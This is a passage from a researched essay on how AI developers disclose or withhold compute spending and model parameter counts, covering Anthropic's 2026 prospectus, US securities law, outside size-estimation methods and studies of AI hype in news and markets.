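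Nobody could test the claim of ten times more capability, because the reported pitch included no test or unit of measurement. Anthropic also predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That was a strong reason to invest in 2023, but the leading company has kept changing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had a weak third quarter in 2026 relative to OpenAI and others.

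### What Anthropic reported in 2026

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on June 1, 2026. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26. It was the first public document in which a leading closed developer reported its spending on computing and could be sued for errors.

Anthropic spent $18.808 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion in the same period of 2025, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra's figure for the third quarter is $9.863 billion, which leaves $8.945 billion for the first half. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and subtracting them from the first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

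| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.4 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.1 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.7 |

Most of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic can therefore accurately describe its efficiency as $1.82 earned per dollar of all compute spending, or as more than $5 earned per dollar spent on compute to serve customers. The lower ratio is better for judging whether the company can pay its bills, since it can't stop training new models without falling behind.

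On a website for prospective shareholders, Anthropic highlighted third-quarter revenue, the number of large customers and a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency. Sacra notes that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute fell that quarter, which the company attributed mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Both statements can be true if they cover different periods or use different measures of efficiency.

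The figures that reporters took from the prospectus cover spending, contracts and suppliers, but don't include a parameter count or FLOP total for any particular Claude model. Neither can be calculated from the R&D total, which combines the work on all of Anthropic's models. In 2023, the company told investors how much compute a model it hadn't yet built would take. Three years later, investors learned its total spending on computing but had no comparable figure for the models it was selling.

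*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, combines the new figures with earlier ones. Spending rises from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion annualized. It grew about fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's. Dollars are an imperfect measure of growth in computing because chips do more work per dollar each year, while a shortage can push rental prices up. But the series uses a consistent unit, and its latest point is a reported expense. No one can offer equally good evidence for how fast the parameter counts of Anthropic's models have grown.

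### One filing, many totals

Readers of Anthropic's prospectus disagreed about how much compute the company had agreed to buy. Some reports gave $518 billion, and Forlini counted up to $567 billion. The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* used the higher figure in its title, and Mowshowitz and Downing both gave about $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic amended the filing and gave its own total of $895.4 billion in commitments, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) explains in detail.

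| Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|
| $518 billion | Close to the $517 billion that The Information counted in September, before the filing |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
| $637 billion | "Compute agreements", in a combination that doesn't match Forlini's components |
| About $800 billion | Probably Forlini's total plus SpaceX's data centers and Anthropic's own |
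| $895.4 billion | All purchase and lease commitments, including some that Anthropic can cancel |

The explanation for the $800 billion figure is inferred from two other amounts that Forlini reports. Anthropic had agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX through 2029. It had also signed leases worth $125.2 billion for Anthropic Direct, a plan to run its own data centers through partners. Adding both to Forlini's total gives $788 billion to $813 billion, if the $417 billion doesn't already include them. No similar addition gives $637 billion. The Culled Criterion is also a weak source, since it credits the article to "AI-Assisted Editorial Staff".

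Parekh had already reported a different total in October, based on a draft of the prospectus. The bill in that draft was up to $750 billion, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

The amended filing makes it possible to sort the commitments by how firmly they bind Anthropic:

- At least $276.2 billion is due to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.
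- About $682 billion remains after subtracting arrangements that Anthropic or a supplier can end, or that depend on conditions nobody has yet met.
- The stated total is $895.4 billion.
- It rises to as much as $1.07 trillion with Anthropic's estimate for agreements that have no fixed price.

A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. Contracts with SpaceX show how much the choice of figure can matter. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) reports that the $1.25-billion-a-month contract runs until May 2029, which makes it worth about $45 billion over three years, but that either side could cancel it with 90 days' notice. The 180 days of revenue that Musk called guaranteed come to about $7.5 billion.

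When compute commitments fall due matters as much as how firm they are. Anthropic updated its total to $900.9 billion on November 10, with $70.7 billion due within 12 months and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could cover the first year's payments without selling anything. The 2030 figure is the fairest to compare with OpenAI's target of $600 billion by that year. Less than a year after Amodei criticized other companies for taking too much risk, Anthropic's obligations through 2030 were about three quarters of OpenAI's planned spending.

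Anthropic's main risk is that its customers aren't bound for nearly as long as it is. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) stresses that customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning in the filing that it may take on obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized". Amodei has said that the company plans for a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the forecasts.

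Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter, $21.9 billion, or 94 percent, was an accounting charge that arose mainly because the company's rising value made its convertible notes worth more. The operating loss was $567 million. Rubio-Licht also mistakenly blamed computing costs for most of the net loss.

None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above the expected range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, passing SpaceX's record of $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares opened the next day at $111.50, 34 percent above the offering price (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

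### What the law punishes

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of securities sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They must show that it contained an untrue statement of a material fact, or left out a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or, usually, that they read the statement. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court called the issuing company's liability "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and the banks that sell the securities can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care.

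Section 11 measures a buyer's losses from the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. Suppose someone bought Anthropic shares at $111.50 and sued over a false statement when the shares were trading at $90. The buyer would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11, because $90 is above the offer price of $83. If the shares had fallen to $60, the buyer could recover up to $23 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes.

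Private fundraising falls under a weaker rule. Investors who relied on Anthropic's 2023 deck or OpenAI's 2026 letter could sue for fraud under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, but they would have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, not just that its forecast was wrong.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies extra protection for forecasts. A company is generally protected if it labels a statement as a forecast and adds meaningful warnings, or if an investor who sues can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. This safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings. The usual justification is that investors can't compare a newcomer's forecasts with a public record of earlier ones, and that the newcomer's owners have an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. OpenAI's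 $1.4 trillion figure and the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus therefore lacked this protection.

A company going public can still defend a forecast that turns out wrong. Under a separate doctrine, courts often dismiss legal claims over forecasts that came with specific warnings, which helps explain why prospectuses contain so many warnings. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it proves mistaken, though it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Now that Anthropic files regular reports, the safe harbor should cover most of its later forecasts, so it can make bolder forecasts about future compute than it did in October.

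### Puffery and AI washing

Courts also dismiss lawsuits over puffery, meaning praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. In *ECA v. JP Morgan Chase* (2009), a federal appeals court held that a bank's statements about its integrity and disciplined risk management were puffery. The phrase "step change" in intelligence in SpaceX's prospectus would probably qualify too, but a parameter count wouldn't, because it is either right or wrong. Anthropic's old claim of "10 times more capable" is harder to classify because it has a number but no unit.

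This gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer vague praise of a model over a specific figure. If the model disappoints, a shareholder can do little to challenge a phrase like "step change", but could compare a stated parameter count with the company's internal records.

US regulators have punished false claims about AI, though the best-known cases were much simpler than a dispute over compute would be. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two small investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying its findings. Delphia had claimed that its machine learning used clients' data to pick investments, but the SEC found that it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser.

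In April 2025, federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that AI completed effectively none of them and that contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand.

These cases were about whether an AI system did what its seller claimed at all. OpenAI and Anthropic do train large models and buy vast amounts of computing power, so a complaint about their figures would more likely be about what those figures include, such as a letter of intent described as a commitment. A company can often defend that wording.

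### Did liability make the claims more exact?

OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia allows the clearest comparison because a private and a public company described the same deal. The list of agreements behind Altman's $1.4 trillion included the 10 gigawatts of Nvidia chips, but Nvidia warned in its November 2025 report to the SEC that it might never sign a final agreement with OpenAI. Nvidia originally planned to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI deployed the chips, but in February 2026 it agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI's shares instead.

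Anthropic also became more exact when it went public. In November 2025 it had announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In its amended prospectus, it reported commitments to the nearest $100 million, broke them down by period, identified which part was conditional and kept its own estimates separate from the total.

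Anthropic also corrected an omission quickly. The first public version had no third-quarter results, and some critics suspected Anthropic of hiding slower growth. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare the results to the required standard. Anthropic added them on November 2, more than two weeks before it priced the shares, which supports his explanation.

Liability was probably only one cause. SEC rules and accounting standards require a company going public to disclose its major contractual obligations, so Anthropic would have had to give a figure even if nobody could sue. No similar rule specifically covers parameter counts or training compute. A shareholder could argue that such a figure was material, but would have to explain why investors needed it when they already had the company's costs, revenue and debts. A company therefore takes less legal risk by not disclosing a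 model's size than by giving a number.

Anthropic has given the public some information about its computing outside the prospectus. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Allocation figures help outsiders judge how fast a company is trying to improve its models. Disclosing them also does a developer little competitive harm, since rivals can't learn from a percentage how much compute went into any one model.

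## Outside estimates of undisclosed parameter counts

Outsiders have to infer a closed model's size from its factual knowledge, its price or its developer's hardware. The best-known recent attempt was *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. In April 2026, Li estimated that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released that month, had 9.7 trillion parameters. By July, a revised version of the paper had cut the estimate to 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

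### Measuring size with obscure facts

A model can often work out the answer to a new arithmetic problem, but it can reliably say when a small town was founded only if it stored the date during training. Research that Li cites suggests that models can store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that has stored more obscure facts probably has more parameters. In mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicts factual knowledge better than the active count does, so the method estimates total parameters.

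Li's test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. A question's tier depends on the smallest of six models that answered it correctly. The models range in size from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of them answered correctly. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the fifth one about when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh one about where a minor river in northern Russia ends.

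In the April version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. Li averaged the scores within each tier, then averaged the seven tiers to get a model's accuracy, A. Across 89 open-weight models with known parameter counts, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of size:

A = 0.132 + 0.147 log₁₀N

N is the number of parameters in billions, and each tenfold increase in N adds 14.7 percentage points to accuracy. The line accounted for about 92 percent of the variation in accuracy (R-squared = 0.917).

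To estimate the size of a closed model, Li used the line in reverse. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9 percent:

log₁₀N = (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 ≈ 3.99

That gives about 9,800 billion parameters, or 9.7 trillion with Li's unrounded numbers.

### How a few points become trillions of parameters

Because the line uses the logarithm of size, adding points to the accuracy multiplies the estimate.

| Error in GPT-5.5's accuracy | Estimate is off by a factor of | Resulting range |
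|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2 | 8.3 to 11.3 trillion |
| 3 points | 1.6 | 6.1 to 15.5 trillion |
| 5 points | 2.2 | 4.4 to 21.2 trillion |
| 7 points | 3.0 | 3.2 to 29.0 trillion |

The last row is close to Li's own 90 percent range of 3.2 trillion to 28.7 trillion. Changing an answer from wrong to right added two marks, so changing just 35 of 1,400 answers could add five points to the score and more than double the estimate.

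Even with an R-squared of 0.917, the line could misjudge many individual models by a factor of two or three. The 89 models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, a factor of nearly 12,000, and over such a range a line can fit well just because trillion-parameter models store far more knowledge than billion-parameter ones. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was also six times the size of the largest model in the fit, so there was no model of known size to test whether the line stayed straight that far.

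### How the figure spread and shrank

The estimates circulated on X and on Chinese websites within days. *Paper Guide* (2026), a reader's guide dated April 29, retold Li's story of asking each new model about an obscure hacking contest at a Chinese university. Besthub.dev reposted an article under the title *API‑Only Probes Reveal GPT, Claude, Gemini Parameter Counts*, which put GPT-5.5 at about 9 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at about 4 trillion. The article included the range, from 0.3 to 3 times each estimate, but its headline said the probes "reveal" parameter counts.

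Two outside researchers then reran Li's code and found two serious problems. They judged 131 of the 1,400 questions ambiguous or wrong, often because several people or places shared a name. They also found that the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't.

This floor mattered because small models tend to guess rather than decline to answer. Suppose a small model gets 5 percent of a hard tier right and 60 percent wrong, and declines to answer the rest. Its score for that tier is −55 percent, but the floor raises this to zero, which adds almost eight points to its overall accuracy. The floor raises GPT-5.5's accuracy little or not at all. Raising only the small models' scores flattens the line, so each extra point of accuracy corresponds to a larger increase in size.

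After removing the floor and the doubtful questions, the two researchers estimated GPT-5.5 at about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 0.26 trillion to 8.3 trillion. They took the change as evidence that the method was too sensitive to its settings, though they thought the basic idea was sound. They didn't propose 1.5 trillion as the true size.

Li largely agreed, and replied with estimates for other settings. The table gives some of them for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning, which the April settings put at 8.8 trillion. (The 9.7 trillion figure was for the model with reasoning turned on.)

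| Models used for the line | Score for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R-squared | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 89 | −1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 trillion |
| All 89 | −1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 trillion |
| All 89 | 0 | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts models | −1 | Yes | 0.792 | 7.8 trillion |
| 37 mixture-of-experts models | −1 | No | 0.802 | 2.6 trillion |
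| 37 mixture-of-experts models | 0 | No effect | 0.673 | 10.4 trillion |

Li chose the settings based on how well they fitted the open models, but a good fit can't establish which settings are right. With a penalty for wrong answers, the fit for the mixture-of-experts models was almost equally good with and without the floor, yet one estimate was three times the other.

Li also acknowledged that the method couldn't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and that the paper was published too early. An AI agent had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, as a test of what the agent could do. Pine AI sells AI agents, so a striking result was good publicity for the company whether or not it was accurate. But Li published the code and questions, which let two strangers find the errors quickly.

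### What the revised paper claims

The revised version stops penalizing wrong answers, which makes the floor irrelevant, and drops 89 doubtful questions. It calls the method "deliberately coarse" and suitable for rough sizes and rankings, not precise counts. It now reports "effective knowledge capacity", the size of a typical open model with the same amount of knowledge.

Li tested the new line by leaving out each of 93 open models in turn and estimating its size from the others. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. The 90 percent range extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and Li warns that the uncertainty is greater above 1 trillion parameters, where the line is based on very few models.

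These results probably make the method look better than it would be on closed models. Li left out open models that refused too many questions or whose later training had degraded their knowledge. That is possible when the true size is known, but nobody can tell whether a closed model should be left out for the same reason. The full results include some very large misses:

| Open-weight model | True size | Estimated size |
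|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 2.2 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 181 billion |
| Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 22 billion |

The published ranges also leave out the uncertainty about scoring. In April, Li's 90 percent range for Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.4 trillion to 12 trillion parameters. The revised estimate is 738 billion, well below the bottom of that range, although the model hadn't changed.

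### Prices, famous texts and interfaces

Before 2026, outsiders mostly estimated model size from prices and speed. A larger model generally needs more hardware for each token it produces, so it tends to be slower and more expensive. In December 2024, the Epoch AI newsletter *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used this to argue that the newest models were probably about a tenth the size of GPT-4. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-4o, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. It served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second, while GPT-4 Turbo, the faster successor to the original GPT-4, reached at most about 55.

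Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, and said this could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower and more expensive than GPT-4o, so Erdil estimated that it had around 400 billion. Both estimates depend on guesses about the companies' profit margins and on a comparison with GPT-4, whose supposed count of 1.8 trillion parameters OpenAI never published. If GPT-4's true count was half that, the estimate for GPT-4o would also be too high.

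*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's parameter count from how accurately it continues passages from 37 well-known works, such as *Alice in Wonderland* and the US Constitution. Almost every developer trains on these works, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. For 19 dense open models, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true count.

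Mixture-of-experts models were much harder to estimate, so Nikolić gives only minimum sizes for them. The minimums were correct for all 16 open models tested but ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. For closed models, whose design is unknown, the method gives minimums of 111 billion parameters for GPT-5.4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6.

These minimums don't establish whether OpenAI stopped making its models larger. Nikolić takes them as a sign that it did, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a minimum of 111 billion parameters. But four of the open models got the same minimum, and their true sizes range from 397 billion to 1 trillion. OpenAI could therefore have more than doubled the size of its models without changing the result.

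Some estimates use the limited technical information that developers still give customers through their interfaces. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called NightVision on 32 open models. Its parameter counts were off by about 53 percent on average when the researchers already knew the model's width, one of its basic dimensions, and by about 65 percent when they had to estimate the width too. The main results cover open models with only 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, so they don't show that the method would be as accurate on a leading closed model, where an average error of 65 percent would be impressive.

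GPT-4o is one of the few closed models that several of these methods cover. Erdil's estimate, with its margin of error, is 100 billion to 400 billion parameters, and Nikolić's minimum is 111 billion. Li's revised line gives about 390 billion, with a range of roughly 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. The three results are compatible, so GPT-4o may well have between 120 billion and 400 billion parameters. The methods disagree about Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku. Li's scores suggest that it shrank between versions 3.5 and 4.5, while Nikolić's minimum rose from 35 billion to 49 billion.

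### Chips, power and spending

Outsiders can estimate training compute from hardware and spending figures, but to get a parameter count they also need the number of training tokens. Suppose they know that a training run took 10²⁶ FLOP, give or take a factor of two, and guess that it used between 15 trillion and 33 trillion tokens. Dividing compute by six times the number of tokens gives anything from about 250 billion to 2.2 trillion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model, this range covers only the active parameters, and the total could be 20 or 30 times larger.

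Outsiders seldom know the compute of a single training run precisely, because figures for spending and power cover many models and uses at once. These figures are more useful for setting an upper limit, since a developer can't have used more compute than its chips could supply.

### What silence costs a developer

When a developer doesn't publish a model's size, other people may supply a number, as happened with the rumor that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters. The developer can't control that number but can choose whether to correct it. If a high estimate pleases investors, the developer can leave it uncorrected and get some of the benefit of exaggerating without saying anything false. There is no evidence that OpenAI encouraged the GPT-5.5 estimate.

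When a developer corrects a rumor about a model's size, it reveals information about the true size. If OpenAI truthfully said that GPT-5.5 had fewer than 4 trillion parameters, Li's revised range would narrow to between 1.5 trillion and 4 trillion. The highest plausible size would then be less than three times the lowest, instead of ten times. Even denials that include no figure can give information away if they become a habit, because once a developer has denied several wrong estimates, people will take its silence about the next one as confirmation. A company that wants to keep the number secret should therefore refuse to comment on all estimates, including damaging ones.

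Better outside estimates would weaken developers' case for withholding parameter counts, because a figure that rivals can already infer is hardly a trade secret. Developers can respond by making their models' size harder to estimate. Ellis and colleagues report that most commercial providers now restrict the technical outputs that earlier methods relied on, perhaps in response to that research. The providers may not have been trying to hide their models' size, since the earlier methods could also recover part of a model's parameters.

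Nikolić suggests a commercial motive for hiding a model's size, which is that customers who knew it could estimate what the model costs to run and therefore the provider's markup. This is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence that any provider withheld a figure for that reason.

A developer can also distort an estimate unintentionally. Newer Claude models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and Li's revised scoring treats a refusal like a wrong answer. Under this scoring, the estimate without extended reasoning is about 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more refusals, not to a smaller model. Anthropic has good reasons to discourage its models from inventing facts, but a developer that wanted its model to look small could use the same kind of training.

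### Which claims outsiders can check

| Claim | How closely outsiders can check it |
|---|---|
| Parameter count of an open-weight model | Exactly |
| A closed model has at least a certain size | Fairly well, if the claimed minimum is low |
| Total parameters of a closed model | Within a factor of about three at best, and worse above 1 trillion |
| A closed model is twice as large as its predecessor | Not reliably |
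| Active parameters or training tokens of a closed model | Hardly at all |
| Training compute of a closed model | Only roughly, and mostly as an upper limit |

In 2024, Erdil gave an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation of models would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-5 has been out for over a year, but outside estimates are still too imprecise to show whether it fits the forecast. Li's revised range for GPT-5 is 0.6 trillion to 6.3 trillion parameters, which extends well below and well above GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion.

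The estimates are more useful for testing Musk's statements about Grok. Li puts Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 2.1 trillion and 2.0 trillion parameters, each with a range from about 0.6 trillion to more than 6 trillion, so Musk's figure of 3 trillion is plausible, whereas 30 trillion would have looked wrong. Li's estimate for the later Grok 4.20 is 689 billion, which fits Musk's account of a move to smaller models, though the difference from the earlier estimates is small enough that it could be estimation error. If Grok 5 has the promised 6 trillion parameters, the same test probably won't distinguish it from a model half that size.

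## Effects on news coverage, funding and expectations

Most people hear about a model's size or cost through the news. Many reporters covering Wu Dao 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 repeated the developer's number without the details needed to interpret it. Researchers have studied AI news in general and how investors respond when companies talk about AI, but there is much less research on claims about scale.

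### Company sources in AI news

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* presents a 2018 study of eight months of AI reporting by six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as used academic sources and six times as many as used government sources.

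A later overview, the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives the 33 percent as a share of individual sources, not of articles, so it is unclear what the figure measures. The overview also describes a Canadian study with similar conclusions, which found that the country's newspapers and broadcasters treated AI mainly as business news and gave little space to critics. According to the version published by Nieman Lab, most of this research predates the boom in coverage of generative AI.

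*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in the New York Times' AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The newspaper usually asked industry insiders for expert comment on what a technology could do. Academics and campaigners appeared less often, typically as skeptics. Barakat doesn't say how many articles the sample contained, and the 67 percent can't be compared directly with the British figures because they measure something else.

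Reporters have a practical reason to rely on insiders for stories about scale, since the people who know a closed model's parameter count work for its developer. The Times rarely used the terms a careful report would need. In Barakat's sample, "chatbot" appeared 180 times, while "large language models" and "natural language processing" appeared fewer than 20 times.

Not all AI news is flattering. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that North American coverage emphasized caution more than coverage elsewhere, though much of the difference reflected a more negative tone in North American news generally. Critical articles can still spread a company's figures, for example by citing a huge parameter count to make a model sound alarming.

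Mainstream outlets also publish most of what people read on the subject. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream online articles about generative AI between January 2022 and July 2025, compared with 4,813 from sources that fact-checkers associate with false information. The ratio depends partly on how many outlets of each kind the JRC monitored.

None of these studies measured how often reporters repeat a parameter count or compute figure, or how often they ask what it includes. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) says that popular reporting equates more compute with better results and commercial success, but it supports this with two references rather than a systematic count.

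### What talk about AI does to share prices

Economists measure investors' responses by abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain or loss that general market movements don't explain. Boyuan Li's *AI Washing* (2025) uses them to study 721 US companies from 2016 to mid-2024. It compares "talk" (how prominently managers discussed their company's AI investment in quarterly investor calls) with "walk" (the share of the company's jobs that involved AI).

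Companies that talked more about AI also employed more AI staff. But when Li compared each company with itself over time, talking more about AI didn't predict more AI staff during the next two years, although it had before 2019.

Investors rewarded the talk anyway. According to the conference poster for *AI Washing*, an increase of one standard deviation in talk went with a gain of 0.2 percent over three days, or $20 million for a company worth $10 billion. The paper itself gives the gain as 0.25 basis points, which is only 0.0025 percent, so "basis point" is probably a slip. The poster also reports that the gain turned into a loss of 1.9 percent within a year, whereas a similar increase in AI staff went with a gain of 9.3 percent over 12 months.

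Li found that after ChatGPT's release, companies whose chief executives had the most to gain from a higher share price increased their talk about AI by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies whose chief executives had the least to gain, with little or no difference in hiring. Companies also talked much more about AI on calls held within a week of selling new shares, and investors rewarded that talk roughly seven times as much as at other times. Li found no matching rise in AI staff, which makes it less likely that these companies were selling shares to pay for real AI projects.

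Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found a similar pattern among about 2,300 Chinese companies between 2018 and mid-2025. They counted AI terms in company documents and had an AI model rate how much the accompanying charts and slides exaggerated. Companies with high scores earned abnormally high returns three to six months after their claims and abnormally low returns over the following six months. But the paper is inconsistent about the starting date. In its methods section, the period starts when the media or regulators first identify a company's exaggeration, and it would be strange for shares to rise after that.

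Wen and Guo's rating method can miss misleading claims about scale. It treats a chart that gives a model's parameters as a sign of substance if the chart matches the text. A company that truthfully advertised a trillion total parameters but left out how few were active would therefore get a good score.

Investors look more discerning in *Analyzing the market's reaction to AI narratives in corporate filings*, a study by Basnet, Elias and colleagues of large and medium-sized US companies' annual reports from 2005 to 2018. About 60 percent of AI mentions described concrete plans, and these raised a company's market value, while vague mentions had no effect. The results may differ from Li's because the study covers an earlier period, when talk about AI still predicted hiring. Investors also have more reason to trust annual reports than remarks on a call, because the reports expose a company to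 more legal risk.

All this research is about exaggeration. *Caught up in the AI rat race* considers the opposite, "AI hushing", in which a company understates its AI investment to keep information from competitors. A study that looks only for exaggeration would miss a developer that hides how large its model is or how much compute it used.

### Announcements by AI developers

Some event studies, which measure abnormal returns around an announcement, involve AI developers directly. Terada (2025), in *Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?*, found that Microsoft's and Apple's shares gained when the companies built OpenAI's technology into their products. ChatGPT's release, according to the paper, had no significant effect on the shares of Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta.

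*OpenAI's technological announcements*, by Chou, Chen and He, found that AI-related shares in Taiwan, which makes much of the world's AI hardware, outperformed comparable shares after OpenAI's announcements. Merely mentioning the technology had less reliable effects. Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* summarizes a study of 59 US regulatory filings that named ChatGPT in early 2023, of which only 23 coincided with a significant abnormal return.

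The market's reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell sharply, is the closest thing to a test of a compute claim. *Silicon Disruption* (2025) found a significant negative effect on US chipmakers' shares. Zhao's *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (2025) found that US companies highly exposed to generative AI earned 1.2 percent more than companies with little exposure. One would expect both results if investors had concluded that AI would need fewer chips and cost its users less.

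But neither study can separate the effect of the $5.6 million training cost from that of R1's quality, low price and free download. Zhao attributes the gain mainly to the free download. A cleaner test would use data from late December 2024, when DeepSeek first published the cost but hadn't yet released R1.

### Venture funding

Studies of private investment differ on how much the AI label is worth to start-ups. Fenwick's *AI Startups Keep Their Market Edge in Q3 2025* (2025), based on a law firm's data, reports that investors valued AI start-ups at 20 times their revenue and other start-ups at eight times. Part of the gap came from AI's larger share of deals worth $100 million or more. *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* found that AI start-ups raised almost the same amount on average as others ($115.18 million compared with $117.98 million). Both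 findings could be right, because a start-up with little revenue can be valued at a high multiple of it without raising more money than its peers.

Timing also seems to matter. In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools?*, Impink and Wright (2025) found that start-ups using generative AI to develop products raised 15 percent less funding than similar start-ups that didn't. Those that aimed at a broad market and adopted the technology within six months of its release raised 30 percent more. Using these tools no longer sets a company apart once many of its competitors use them too.

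Journalists also sometimes overstate the evidence that companies exaggerate. TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* (2019) said that 40 percent of Europe's 2,830 AI start-ups didn't use AI as an important part of their products. MMC Ventures, the investment firm behind the study, had reported only that it found no evidence of AI in those companies' websites and other materials.

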